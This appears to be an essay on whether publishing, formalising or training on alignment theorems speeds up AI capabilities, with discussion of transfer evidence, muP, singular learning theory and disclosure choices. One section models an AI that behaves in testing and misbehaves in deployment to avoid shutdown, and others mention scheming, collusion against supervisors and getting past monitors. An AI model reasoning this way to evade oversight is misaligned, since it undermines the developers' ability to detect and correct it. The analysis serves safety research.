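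The comparison also depends on which collection the developer would otherwise use. The right-hand column below shows what fraction of a doubling 1,000 new items would provide, assuming that a prover improves by the same amount each time its collection doubles.

| Existing collection | Size | 1,000 items as a share | Part of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof's formal statements | 80 million | 0.00125% | 0.00002 |
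| AlphaProof's original informal problems | 1 million | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| Proofs in Mathlib | 255,000 | 0.4% | 0.006 |
| NanoProof's proof trees | 92,927 | 1.1% | 0.015 |
| DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* | 7,559 | 13% | 0.18 |

The bottom row is probably the fairest comparison for research-level problems, because that collection includes many open ones. By that comparison, 1,000 good alignment problems would add noticeably to the public supply, but would fall far short of doubling it.

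ByteDance's findings on CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems that often introduce new concepts, suggest that novelty also matters. *Seed-Prover 1.5* calls combinatorics a frequent weakness of language models and formal provers. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in AlphaProof, which succeeded on problems built from a fixed library of concepts, and they describe expanding that library as a hard next step. Alignment theory is full of new concepts, so a developer who wanted its prover to handle unfamiliar definitions better might find a thousand statements about agents, judges and off switches more useful than another thousand inequalities.

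The second finding is that a training set becomes less useful as the model improves. During ByteDance's training, the share of proof attempts that succeeded rose from about 50% to nearly 90% in a little over 1,000 steps. By then, the model had little left to learn from most of the statements, so developers who reach this stage need harder ones.

But developers have other ways to get harder statements. When AlphaProof failed on a difficult problem, it could generate many variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and train on those before trying the original again. With enough computing power, this raised the share of historical olympiad problems it solved by about 15 percentage points over a long search alone. ByteDance formalised graduate textbooks. A developer who wants new definitions can also have a model translate papers from theoretical computer science, economics or any other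 field with many definitions. As automatic formalisation improves, developers can more easily replace statements written by outsiders.

Variants also give one argument for the opposite conclusion. If a single hard lemma can be the starting point for millions of practice problems, counting it as one item understates its value. Hubert and colleagues showed that practising on variants helps AlphaProof with the original lemma, which is a much weaker result than making it better at mathematics in general. The same procedure also works equally well from any of the thousands of hard problems already in Lean.

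The supply of statements may not limit training. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, points out that when an AI makes thousands of attempts in a feedback loop, the speed of proof checking determines how much it can learn in a given time. If a developer already has more suitable statements than its AI has time to practise on, the 1,000 lemmas will just replace other problems.

The contribution is therefore likely to be well under 1% of a prover's useful practice in most cases. It could reach several per cent if the statements are all hard, unlike anything in existing collections, and available when developers are short of such problems.

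### Whether the improvement spreads

A better prover is a safety concern mainly if learning to prove theorems also makes a model better at other things, such as writing software or planning. The best-controlled evidence on this is from informal mathematics, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The study first compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most models that had improved at mathematics had not improved elsewhere. Gains carried over to other tasks more in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

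The comparison could not show the cause, because the models differed in many ways. Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's step-by-step solutions, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. These are some of their results, as percentages.

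| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points and the science score by 15. Imitation lowered the programming score and made the model much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning changing the model less. It mostly shifted the use of words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so", while imitation also shifted many words unrelated to the task.

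The planning result may overstate what the model learned. Both methods raised the score from about 11% to between 65% and 69%, and so did a second kind of imitation, which used solutions without long reasoning. Three different ways of studying mathematics seem unlikely to have all taught the model the same amount about planning. Perhaps the untrained model could already plan but answered in the wrong form, and any training on questions and answers fixed that.

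Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative improvement on other tasks by the average relative improvement in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, they report a headline figure of about 80% on other reasoning tasks. Without the planning test, the scores in their results give about 15%. Mathematics still helped with programming and science, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

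For a theory project, the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning is more useful than the exact size of the effect. If Huan and colleagues' results carry over to Lean, releasing a list of unproved statements is a bigger concern than releasing a full library of proofs, contrary to what people often assume. A developer can train a model on the list by reinforcement learning, and the resulting skills would transfer more widely than those learned by imitating proofs.

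Huan and colleagues' results may not carry over to training in Lean. In their experiment, the model reasoned in English and the check covered only its final answer. In Lean, the check covers every step, and much of what a prover learns is specific to Lean, such as which tactic closes which kind of goal. The published tests of AlphaProof, ByteDance's prover and NanoProof are all mathematical, and Kim and Yun report gains on formal proofs, so these results give little evidence of how training in Lean affects performance in programming or science.

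AlphaProof could hardly have shown such transfer, because its 3-billion-parameter network outputs only a list of possible next steps in a Lean proof and an estimate of how far there is to go. It cannot write an email or plan an experiment. NanoProof has a similar design. Any contribution these systems made to general AI came through the people who built them and the methods those people learned.

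Transfer is more plausible for provers like ByteDance's, which reasons in ordinary language, searches Mathlib, runs Python and sends lemmas to Lean. During training, its tool calls per problem fell from about 15 to about 10, and its average response shrank from 28,000 tokens to 17,000. It also got better at problems that needed very long responses. These habits look useful for an AI agent that writes software. Lean is also a programming language, so some overlap with coding is likely.

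Anecdotes from people who train models are mixed on whether training in one domain improves performance in others. One alignment researcher proposed a dataset for teaching models philosophy and reported that researchers at AI companies often thought it was too far from ordinary use to help much, because training on a single domain rarely generalizes far at small scale. The same researcher had seen earlier Claude models, which could do far harder mathematics, justify a choice in a decision problem by claiming that zero is greater than one. However, asking models to think step by step began as a simple trick and led to today's reasoning models, which improved at almost everything.

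Transfer from extra theorems may be weaker in frontier models than in Qwen3-14B-Base, the 14-billion-parameter model that Huan and colleagues trained. That model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning on programming or science, so mathematics could still help it a lot. A leading company trains its models on programming directly, with far more problems than it would get from a theory group, so these models have probably already learned most of the general habits that mathematics can teach. However, larger models also tend to generalise better, and experiments on smaller models can't show the net effect.

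### Kosoy's argument and what happened next

In 2024, soon after DeepMind announced AlphaProof, Vanessa Kosoy argued online that working on AI proof assistants might be a good way to reduce risk from AI. Kosoy thought they could greatly speed up agent foundations research, and would become more helpful as AI became more powerful. Kosoy expected them to contribute only weakly to AI capabilities, because progress in AI did not come mainly from theorems. If that ever changed, Kosoy argued, it would be good news, because people would finally understand what they were building. Kosoy was defending a hypothetical safety-focused project that kept its methods secret, and did not regard DeepMind's parent company as a responsible actor.

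A critic answered that the assistants themselves might do little for AI research, but the danger was that the techniques for building them would be used in general models with better reasoning. The critic quoted Google DeepMind's (2024) announcement of AlphaProof, which also mentioned a system built on Gemini that reasoned in ordinary language, did not need problems translated into Lean, and had shown promising results on the same olympiad problems.

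Kosoy replied that mathematics was a special case because large amounts of labelled data were hard to generate in other fields. The critic thought that foundation models would eventually be good enough to provide the labels by judging individual steps of reasoning. The critic also doubted that a secretive outside project could afford the computing power, and expected good ideas developed inside a company to spread through it.

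The critic was right about where the techniques would be useful. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became the standard way to train general reasoning models, and Huan and colleagues showed experimentally that training a model on mathematics can improve its programming. Models now provide labels too. To train the part of its system that breaks a theorem into lemmas, ByteDance used both Lean and a language model that judged whether the breakdown made sense.

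But formal provers don't seem to have been the main source of these advances. By late 2025, models that reasoned in ordinary language were well ahead of them. *Seed-Prover 1.5* compares DeepSeek-Math-V2, whose prose proofs got a nearly perfect score on the 2024 Putnam competition, with AlphaProof, which solved 56% of a generally easier set of Putnam problems while using about 500 chip-days on each problem. ByteDance then used a prose prover to help its Lean prover. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was also put into Lean last. Ideas seem to have moved from general models to formal provers at least as much as the other way.

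Kosoy was right that the theorems would matter little, but wrong to expect that the lack of automatic checks in other fields would keep the techniques confined to mathematics. Kosoy's proposal remains untested, since the strongest provers came from large companies. It matters for the training-signal claim that both sides were worried about methods, and that neither suggested an individual theorem about agents would make general models noticeably stronger.

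### Whether outside contributions are redundant

A newer argument holds that outsiders need not worry much about helping to train general abilities, because AI companies already spend so much on mathematics, programming and AI research that a few outsiders could hardly change the result. The argument came up during a debate in late 2026, from supporters of making AI deliberately better at conceptual reasoning, the kind of thinking people need when they can neither run an experiment nor write a proof.

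According to an earlier estimate from the same debate, if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%. If another tenth joined to work directly on capabilities, progress would speed up by perhaps 3%, since the field is crowded and depends heavily on computing power. These are guesses, but they imply that a theory group with a thousandth of the safety researchers would speed up progress by less than 0.001%.

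One objection is that "it would have happened anyway" is too easy to say. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that this reasoning should meet a high standard of evidence, because AI companies have strong incentives to accept it and few people have time to refute it. The harm also comes later and is hard to trace. This is good advice, but it doesn't help a theorist judge whether the argument meets that standard for 1,000 lemmas.

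Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, disputes the related argument that outsiders' ideas about AI cannot matter because researchers at the companies have already thought of them. Cameron D. points out that some questions have so many parts and possible connections to other fields that experts cannot have explored them all, so an outsider may find something new. How to train AI is such a question. If an alignment theorist invents a better way to reward partial arguments, it would be rash to assume that every company already has it. A list of lemmas is different because companies have an obvious substitute for it.

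Another critic accused supporters of holding conflicting beliefs. They seemed to think that AI could easily be made better at conceptual reasoning, that conceptual reasoning overlaps with the skills AI research needs, and that nobody could easily improve those skills further. One supporter answered with an analogy. Someone who speaks Ainu, a language with very few speakers, could probably make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu. This would not make them much better at debating ethics in English, although the two tasks overlap heavily, because the models already have most of the skills and lack only the language.

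An AI prover that practises on alignment theory in Lean may learn little that helps it elsewhere. If it trains on lemmas about debate, for example, it may mainly learn the definitions and the standard tricks for using them, while relying on a general ability to prove things that it already had. It would then improve a lot at debate theory and only a little at anything else. If so, a theorist who wants help from AI provers should welcome the training.

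Training data can also be worth more to a company than its size suggests if it targets failures the company has seen. Mechanize, which builds training environments, describes each one as a week's work by an engineer who has noticed a particular failure in a frontier model and designed exercises to fix it. If each of 1,000 alignment lemmas saved a developer a week of this work, the list would be worth about 20 years of an engineer's time. But few alignment lemmas would happen to target such failures, and the company would still have to find out which ones did.

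The redundancy argument is weakest for skills that companies do not train. One of its supporters worries more about these skills than about general ability. For example, an AI might get better at finding flaws in the methods people use to control it. Companies have little commercial reason to teach that, so even a small outside contribution could matter.

In the same debate, williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that the main danger is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. williawa holds that today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weak conceptual reasoning helps keep this from turning into coherent plans. Better conceptual reasoning would then be dangerous even if it did not speed up AI progress. The people williawa is answering also consider scheming a bigger downside than faster progress,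 but they expect the benefits to safety research to outweigh it.

Proving theorems is a different skill from conceptual reasoning, and a model that can prove a lemma about collusion need not be any more inclined to collude. But some alignment theory concerns questions that a scheming AI would face, such as when two copies of a program can cooperate against a supervisor, or how rarely a system must misbehave to escape detection. A general model trained on thousands of these problems would get practice in working out the answers. In such a training set, the subject of the problems matters much more than their number.

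### Why the distinction survives

The strong form of the training-signal claim is true only if the training noticeably improves general ability, and the evidence suggests that the effect is small in most cases. A thousand statements are usually a small share of a prover's useful practice, only some of the resulting improvement carries over to other subjects, and a developer without those statements could find or generate others.

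Usefulness for training also doesn't distinguish alignment theory from the rest of mathematics. A statement about debate and a statement about knots give a prover similar practice if they are equally hard and equally unfamiliar. If formal statements were dangerous in themselves, an alignment group would prevent almost none of the danger by withholding its thousand statements, because OpenAI's October release covered hundreds of problems and mathematicians are constantly adding to Mathlib. Calling some mathematics capability-light therefore requires other reasons, such as what engineers would learn from reading a theorem.

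Any formal statement therefore has some training value, as the training-signal claim holds, but this does not mean that the old distinction has disappeared. A theorist with forty unproved lemmas about debate can treat their training value as a very small downside, because forty lemmas are about half a per cent of *Formal Conjectures* and a far smaller share of what a company has in private. A theorist who writes a program that generates endless debate lemmas, each slightly beyond what the current model can prove, has made something much closer to a training method, and should treat it as capabilities research even if every lemma is about honesty.

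An experiment could test this judgement. A research group would train two copies of a general model in Lean with equal computing power, but replace a tenth of one copy's ordinary mathematics with alignment theory of similar difficulty. It would then compare the two on programming, science, planning and attempts to get past a monitor. Roughly equal scores on the first three would suggest that the subject of the theorems makes little difference to general ability. It would be more worrying if the copy trained on alignment theory got past the monitor more often, and this would give theorists a reason to keep some topics out of training even when the number of theorems is small.

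## Judging whether a theorem itself helps build stronger AI

Reading a theorem may help an engineer build a stronger model, even if nobody trains a model on it. This depends on the theorem's content. An engineer planning a training run might learn a lot from a theorem about learning rates, but has no use for one about knots.

### Four questions

A theorist can judge a result by asking four questions:

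1. Does it say how to train, design or run a model better?
2. How many further steps lie between it and a working method?
3. Could AI agents now take those steps cheaply?
4. Would a company reach the same method anyway?

A step here is anything that might fail, such as extending a theorem from random networks to trained ones, finding a fast algorithm, or testing the algorithm on a large model. We ask what a company would do anyway to find the result's counterfactual contribution, meaning how much difference the result makes. If a company would have found the method by itself three months later, the theorem speeds that company up by three months at most.

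AI agents matter most when the steps take little time or compute to check. Suppose a result is five steps from a working method, and a single attempt at each step has a 20% chance of success. With one attempt per step, the whole chain has a 0.2⁵ chance of working, or about 0.03%. If agents make ten independent attempts at each step and can tell when one succeeds, each step works 89% of the time and the whole chain works 57% of the time. But if one of the five steps allows only a single attempt, perhaps because it needs a huge training run, the chance falls to 13%. With two such steps, it is under 3%. A theorist should therefore look hardest for steps that agents can't keep retrying until they succeed.

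### A rule for learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a network's weights. Training is slow if the rate is too low and unstable if it is too high. The best value changes as networks grow, and finding it by trial and error on the largest models is too expensive. The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, is a rule for adjusting it. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived the rule by studying what happens to networks as they become infinitely wide.

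A single unit that multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the products is enough to show the main idea. Suppose each input is +1 or −1. Before training, the weights are random and about 1/√*n* in size. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about 1, however large *n* is. Adam, a widely used training method, then moves each weight by about η per step. If the sum needs to increase, every weight moves in the direction that raises it, so the changes add up instead of cancelling, and the sum grows by about η*n*.

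With a learning rate η of 0.001, one step changes the sum by about 0.26 when *n* is 256, and by about 8.2 when *n* is 8,192, which is much larger than the original sum. Dividing η by 32, the ratio of the two widths, brings the change in the wider network back to 0.26. So for these weights, η should be proportional to 1/*n*.

The full rule treats the input and output layers differently. It lets engineers find good settings on a small network and use them on a large one. Yang, Hu and their colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published version, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training.

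By the four questions, muP is clearly capabilities research. It gives a method for training models, and using it means changing a training program and running some checks on small networks. An AI agent could probably do this in an afternoon, though people never found it very hard. A company might have found the main pattern anyway by training networks of several widths and plotting the best learning rate for each. That limits how much difference the theory made, but having the result even a few months earlier matters when it applies so directly to training. A theorist who found a similar rule today should judge it the same way, even if the project began as an attempt to understand what networks learn.

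### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is harder to judge. It starts from the fact that a network can do the same thing with many different weights. For example, a model might have two parameters, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. If its loss (its error on the data) is *a*² + *b*², only settings near the centre are good, and about 0.008% of settings have a loss below 0.0001. If its loss is (*ab*)², the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross, and about 5.6% of settings have a loss below 0.0001. The centre of the cross, where the two lines meet, is a singularity.

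The statistician Sumio Watanabe showed how to measure this difference. The share of settings within ε of the lowest loss shrinks roughly like ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1 for *a*² + *b*² and ½ for (*ab*)². A Bayesian learner, which gives every setting a probability and updates it as data arrive, compares regions of settings after *N* examples by the approximate score

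*N* *L* + λ log *N*,

where *L* is the lowest average loss in the region. It favours the region with the lower score.

Suppose a simple solution has a λ of 100, and a complex one has a λ of 150 but an average loss lower by 0.001. After 100,000 examples, the complex solution's lower loss reduces its score by 100 compared with the simple solution, but its higher λ adds 576, so the learner favours the simple solution. After a million examples, the reduction is 1,000 and the addition is 691, so the learner favours the complex one. Alignment researchers want to know when such a switch happens because a model that behaved well with the simple solution may behave differently with the complex one.

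The formula doesn't show how to train a better model, but a full account might lead to new optimisers (the procedures that update a network's weights) that quickly guide models to useful singularities. This would take at least five steps. Researchers would have to connect the theory of Bayesian learners with how people actually train networks, estimate λ quickly for billions of weights, and find out which singularities go with useful abilities. Then they would have to turn this into an update rule and show that it beats existing optimisers in a large training run.

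AI agents could write and test many fast estimators of λ, and try many update rules on small networks. They would find it much harder to work out which singularities are useful, since nobody has a reliable check for this, and the large training run would stay expensive. With the illustrative numbers above, two steps that allow only one attempt bring the chance of success below 3%. Companies also constantly look for better optimisers. One method, sharpness-aware minimisation, already steers training towards settings where small changes to the weights do little harm, and it did not come from singular learning theory.

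Each result therefore has to be judged separately. A theorem giving λ for a narrow class of small networks seems safe to treat as adding little to AI capabilities. A fast, accurate way to track λ while a frontier model trains would be much closer to muP, because most of the remaining work would be code and experiments. But alignment researchers need the same tool to notice when a model's internal solution changes. A funder has to compare the two uses, even if the tool is labelled as safety work.

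### A theorem about tests and deployment

Results in decision theory can be relevant to safety without giving engineers anything to build. Suppose an AI wants to misbehave without getting caught. Its developer tests it once and then deploys it, and the AI can't tell the two situations apart or remember whether it has already been tested. If it misbehaves in the test, the developer shuts it down and it gets a payoff of 0. If it behaves in the test and misbehaves in deployment, it gets 4. If it behaves both times, it gets 1. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein studied this game in the 1990s as a puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a road with two identical exits.

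The AI can choose only a probability *p* of behaving each time. Its average payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which is highest when *p* is ⅔. The puzzle is whether an AI with this plan would want to change it once it is in one of the two situations. If it considers the test and deployment equally likely, misbehaving is worth 2 on average and behaving is worth 1.5. It would then always misbehave, get caught in the test and receive nothing.

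The mistake is in the probabilities. The AI always reaches the test, but reaches deployment only two thirds of the time. Weighting the situations by how often they occur gives a 60% chance that the AI is in the test. Behaving and misbehaving are then both worth 1.6, so the AI has no reason to abandon its plan. A general theorem shows that the best plan always passes this check when an agent uses the right weights.

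This theorem describes consistent reasoning and gives no method for training, designing or running a model better. Nobody can list the steps from it to a stronger model, so agents have nothing to carry out. A company that wanted a model to do well in such games could reward the total payoff, and reinforcement learning would move *p* towards ⅔ without the theorem. By the four questions, then, the theorem adds very little to capabilities. Someone may find an engineering use for it later, as cryptographers did for number theory, but a theorist can't act on a use that nobody has suggested. Showing the theorem to a model that might be scheming would be a separate risk.

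### Does theory favour safety?

In May 2026, alignment researchers argued online about whether better theory helps safety more than capabilities. Those who thought it does pointed out that theory has hardly affected the development of deep learning in more than twenty years, with muP as an exception. One compared this with the US economy, which has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, but not because of growth economists. People improve capabilities by trying many things and keeping what works, whereas a safety method has to work every time. So knowing in advance whether a method will work should help safety more.

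The critic replied that many theoretical results are only *not yet* useful for capabilities. One example was optimisers from singular learning theory. Another was computational mechanics, which studies what a system has to remember about the past to predict the future. A complete account might show what a model cannot do and why. That would help people who want to understand the model, but its developer could also use that knowledge to train a model without the weakness.

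The supporters' argument is sound but limited, because it relies on a difference in how expensive failed attempts are, and they are expensive in some capabilities work too. A company can't repeat its largest training run twenty times with different learning rates, which is why muP was useful. This exception suggests that we should expect others in theory that predicts what will happen at scales where few people can afford an experiment.

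There could be many such cases. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses training ideas that help little in small runs but a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a network design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run with 100,000 times as much computing power. Engineers who tried it only in small runs might discard it. A theorem they could use to identify which small gains would grow could be worth more to a company than any one of the ideas.

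The historical record also comes from a time when proving a theorem took a lot of specialist labour. If a proof takes a specialist a year and an experiment takes a week, engineers will run the experiment even when they would learn more from the proof. AI provers have reduced that labour. AI agents also reduce the labour of running experiments, but a large training run still needs the same chips, so theory now takes fewer resources relative to large experiments than it used to. Theory's small influence over the past twenty years is therefore weaker evidence about its influence over the next few.

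But the effort of proving theorems was probably only one reason theory had so little influence. Many theorems about neural networks assume infinite width, random weights or an ideal learner, and automating proofs doesn't make these assumptions true. Provers will help capabilities most where a useful method already exists on paper and the remaining work is mathematics and code. They will change much less where people are missing a concept, as in the theory of which singularities are useful. Theory still seems to help safety more than capabilities, but less reliably than it did, and theory about scaling is the clearest exception.

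### OpenAI's forecast and the fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI expects that AI may soon improve how people train AI. In November, its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), with figures on how well the company's base models predict text before the later training that teaches them to reason and follow instructions. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

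The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. OpenAI reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. In natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

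The loss has fallen unusually fast this year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

This year's famous theorems probably didn't cause the acceleration, which began in February. OpenAI's ten mathematical results came in August and its mass release in October. By OpenAI's own account, pretraining improved before the breakthroughs in mathematics. Unpublished theoretical work could still have contributed, but a loss curve can't show whether it did, because it records only how good each model was, not how people improved it.

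There is also an ordinary explanation, which gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of human research at once. It could then have used its spare computing power for several larger training runs in a row. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation. This seems right, because it accounts for both the long flat period and the sudden fall without assuming any new source of ideas.

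The sevenfold figure may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test text is small and that the figures may not account for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the models divide text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some earlier progress and make the later fall look steeper by comparison.

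Loss is a poor measure of overall ability too. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives Anthropic's loss curve, explains that loss leaves out this later stage of training. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore doesn't mean that AI capabilities are improving seven times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no comparable change.

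There is better evidence that AI *labour* speeds up AI research. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), OpenAI credits its coding agent Codex with contributing to insights about pretraining. The company also found that agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets a separate METR study as showing that extra AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress. This labour includes writing code, running experiments and finding bugs, so a company could double its speed without proving any useful theorems.

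The forecast for 2027 depends partly on whether pretraining ideas are as easy to check as proofs. Lean can check a finished proof with little computing power, but testing an idea that works only at large scale takes a large training run. Outsiders estimate that the longest such runs take three to four months. Davidson thinks scale dependence will probably slow research only slightly, given how companies are likely to measure their progress. If he is right, agents could improve pretraining quickly by experiment, and companies would need outside theorems less. If scale dependence slows research more than that, a theorem for predicting the results of large runs from small ones becomes much more valuable, and theorists should worry more about finding one.

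Limits on training could make this judgment matter even more. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below certain loss levels until they can understand and monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. These could leak to other developers, or let a company catch up very quickly if it broke the agreement. So even if nobody is using a new rule like muP under such a limit, a theorist can't assume it is harmless, since a company could apply several years' worth of such rules in its next training run.

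## Choosing what to publish, formalise and show to a model

Judging what engineers would learn from a theorem is useful only while the theorist still controls who sees it. A theorist can release a finished or half-finished result in five main ways. Each provides a different mix of mathematical content, text for a model to imitate, and problems for it to practise on.

| Option | Who learns the content | Text to imitate | Practice problems | Main cost |
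|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose only | Everyone | The prose proof | Yes, after translation into Lean | Readers have to check the proof by hand |
| Prose and Lean code | Everyone | Both proofs | Yes, ready to use | Time spent preparing the code |
| Statements without proofs | Everyone learns the claims | Very little | Yes, ready to use | Nobody can check the proofs, and others may publish one first |
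| Selected groups | The recipients and anyone they tell | None unless it leaks | None unless it leaks | Few people look for errors, and there is little public credit |
| Private | Nobody | None | None | No outside checking, credit or help |

A project's content and drawbacks usually matter more to the choice than the training columns, because one project usually adds well under 1% to a prover's useful practice.

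### What each option protects

Holding back the Lean code protects very little once the prose is public, because a company can have a model translate the theorems into Lean. It also deprives readers of the quickest way to check a long proof, which they need most when a machine wrote it. The theorist should therefore publish both the prose and the code if the content is harmless, and neither if it is dangerous. The exception is code that does more than state and prove the theorem, such as a program that generates new lemmas at any chosen difficulty, which the theorist can leave out while publishing the rest.

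Publishing statements without proofs works well for unfinished research. Thomas Bloom did this with Paul Erdős's problems, working out the most sensible version of each ambiguous one (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Scientific American reports that AI tools then helped get about 100 of the problems marked as solved within months, mostly by finding answers in existing papers. An alignment group that posted its conjectures might likewise learn that an economist had settled one of them decades ago.

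Withholding is much less useful for a finished proof. Once a theorist announces that a lemma is true, everyone knows which version to attempt, and a strong prover may find its own proof for a few thousand dollars. The theorist might keep the proof secret for a few weeks, during which no colleague can check it for mistakes.

Sharing a result with selected groups keeps it private only if the groups are small. If each recipient has a 5% chance of passing the result on within a year, the chance of a leak is 14% with three recipients and 40% with ten. People also pass on the fact that a result exists without meaning to reveal anything.

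Keeping work completely private lets errors go uncorrected. GPT Sol could find the gap in Critch's theorem on cooperating programs only because the proof was public. If Critch had kept it private, later private work might have relied on the mistake.

Publishing a result also adds it to the text that future models learn from. This matters for a few subjects, such as how rarely an AI must misbehave to avoid detection. Authors can include a canary string, a unique line of text that developers can search for to exclude a document from training. The string works only if developers search for it and nobody copies the document without it.

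### Two disputes about unpublished work

A theorist can reveal an idea before choosing any of these options. Most of the best AI provers run on a company's computers, so using one means showing unpublished work to a company that may be trying to solve the same problem.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent much of a year working on equations for fluids as a personal collaboration. They used several models, including Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September and announced its Navier–Stokes proof a week later. That proof also uses a smooth outside force.

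Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports Buckmaster's complaint. He was alarmed to hear that OpenAI had used smooth forcing, because almost nobody else he knew was using it. He asked whether its model had trained on the Codex sessions and says he got no answer. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Buckmaster wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything", but he has asked for an independent investigation.

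OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, and says that they accessed no specific user data. It acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort, and that it later connected the rumour with the pair. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

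The similarity between the two projects is weak evidence that one influenced the other. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on an already public strategy from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI had assigned agents to every official version of the Navier–Stokes problem, including the two that allow an outside force, and its result on the Euler equations used no force. These facts make independent discovery plausible, but they don't rule out some influence through training, which outsiders can't check.

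Another mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, has made a similar complaint. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT before OpenAI announced the first known non-sofic group, an object from his field. Thom was surprised that the proof took the same route as his own earlier work, because most researchers favoured a different one. He asked whether his chats had entered the training data or been available to the system, and an OpenAI researcher replied that they had not. Thom does not claim to have proof that his chats were used, but he considers the denial too broad to be justified and has asked OpenAI to explain its basis.

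The dispute in biology began on 23 September, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the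 company's biology team cannot access them.

An idea can reach a company when someone reads a transcript, a model trains on it, or people talk. OpenAI and Anthropic both deny reading the transcripts. Anthropic also denies training on them, while OpenAI leaves open a small possibility that it did. Talk is the only confirmed route, since OpenAI says a rumour started its effort. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has an unpatched bug can now be enough for people to set agents to find it. So a theorist who keeps a proof off every hosted model but hints at it over dinner may still prompt a company to look for it.

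### What alignment theorists stand to lose

Being beaten to a proof is less of a problem in alignment theory than in a mathematical career. If OpenAI spent millions of dollars proving a lemma about oversight that a theorist was working on, the theorist would lose the credit. But everyone would have the result, which should please a theorist who mainly wants the answer.

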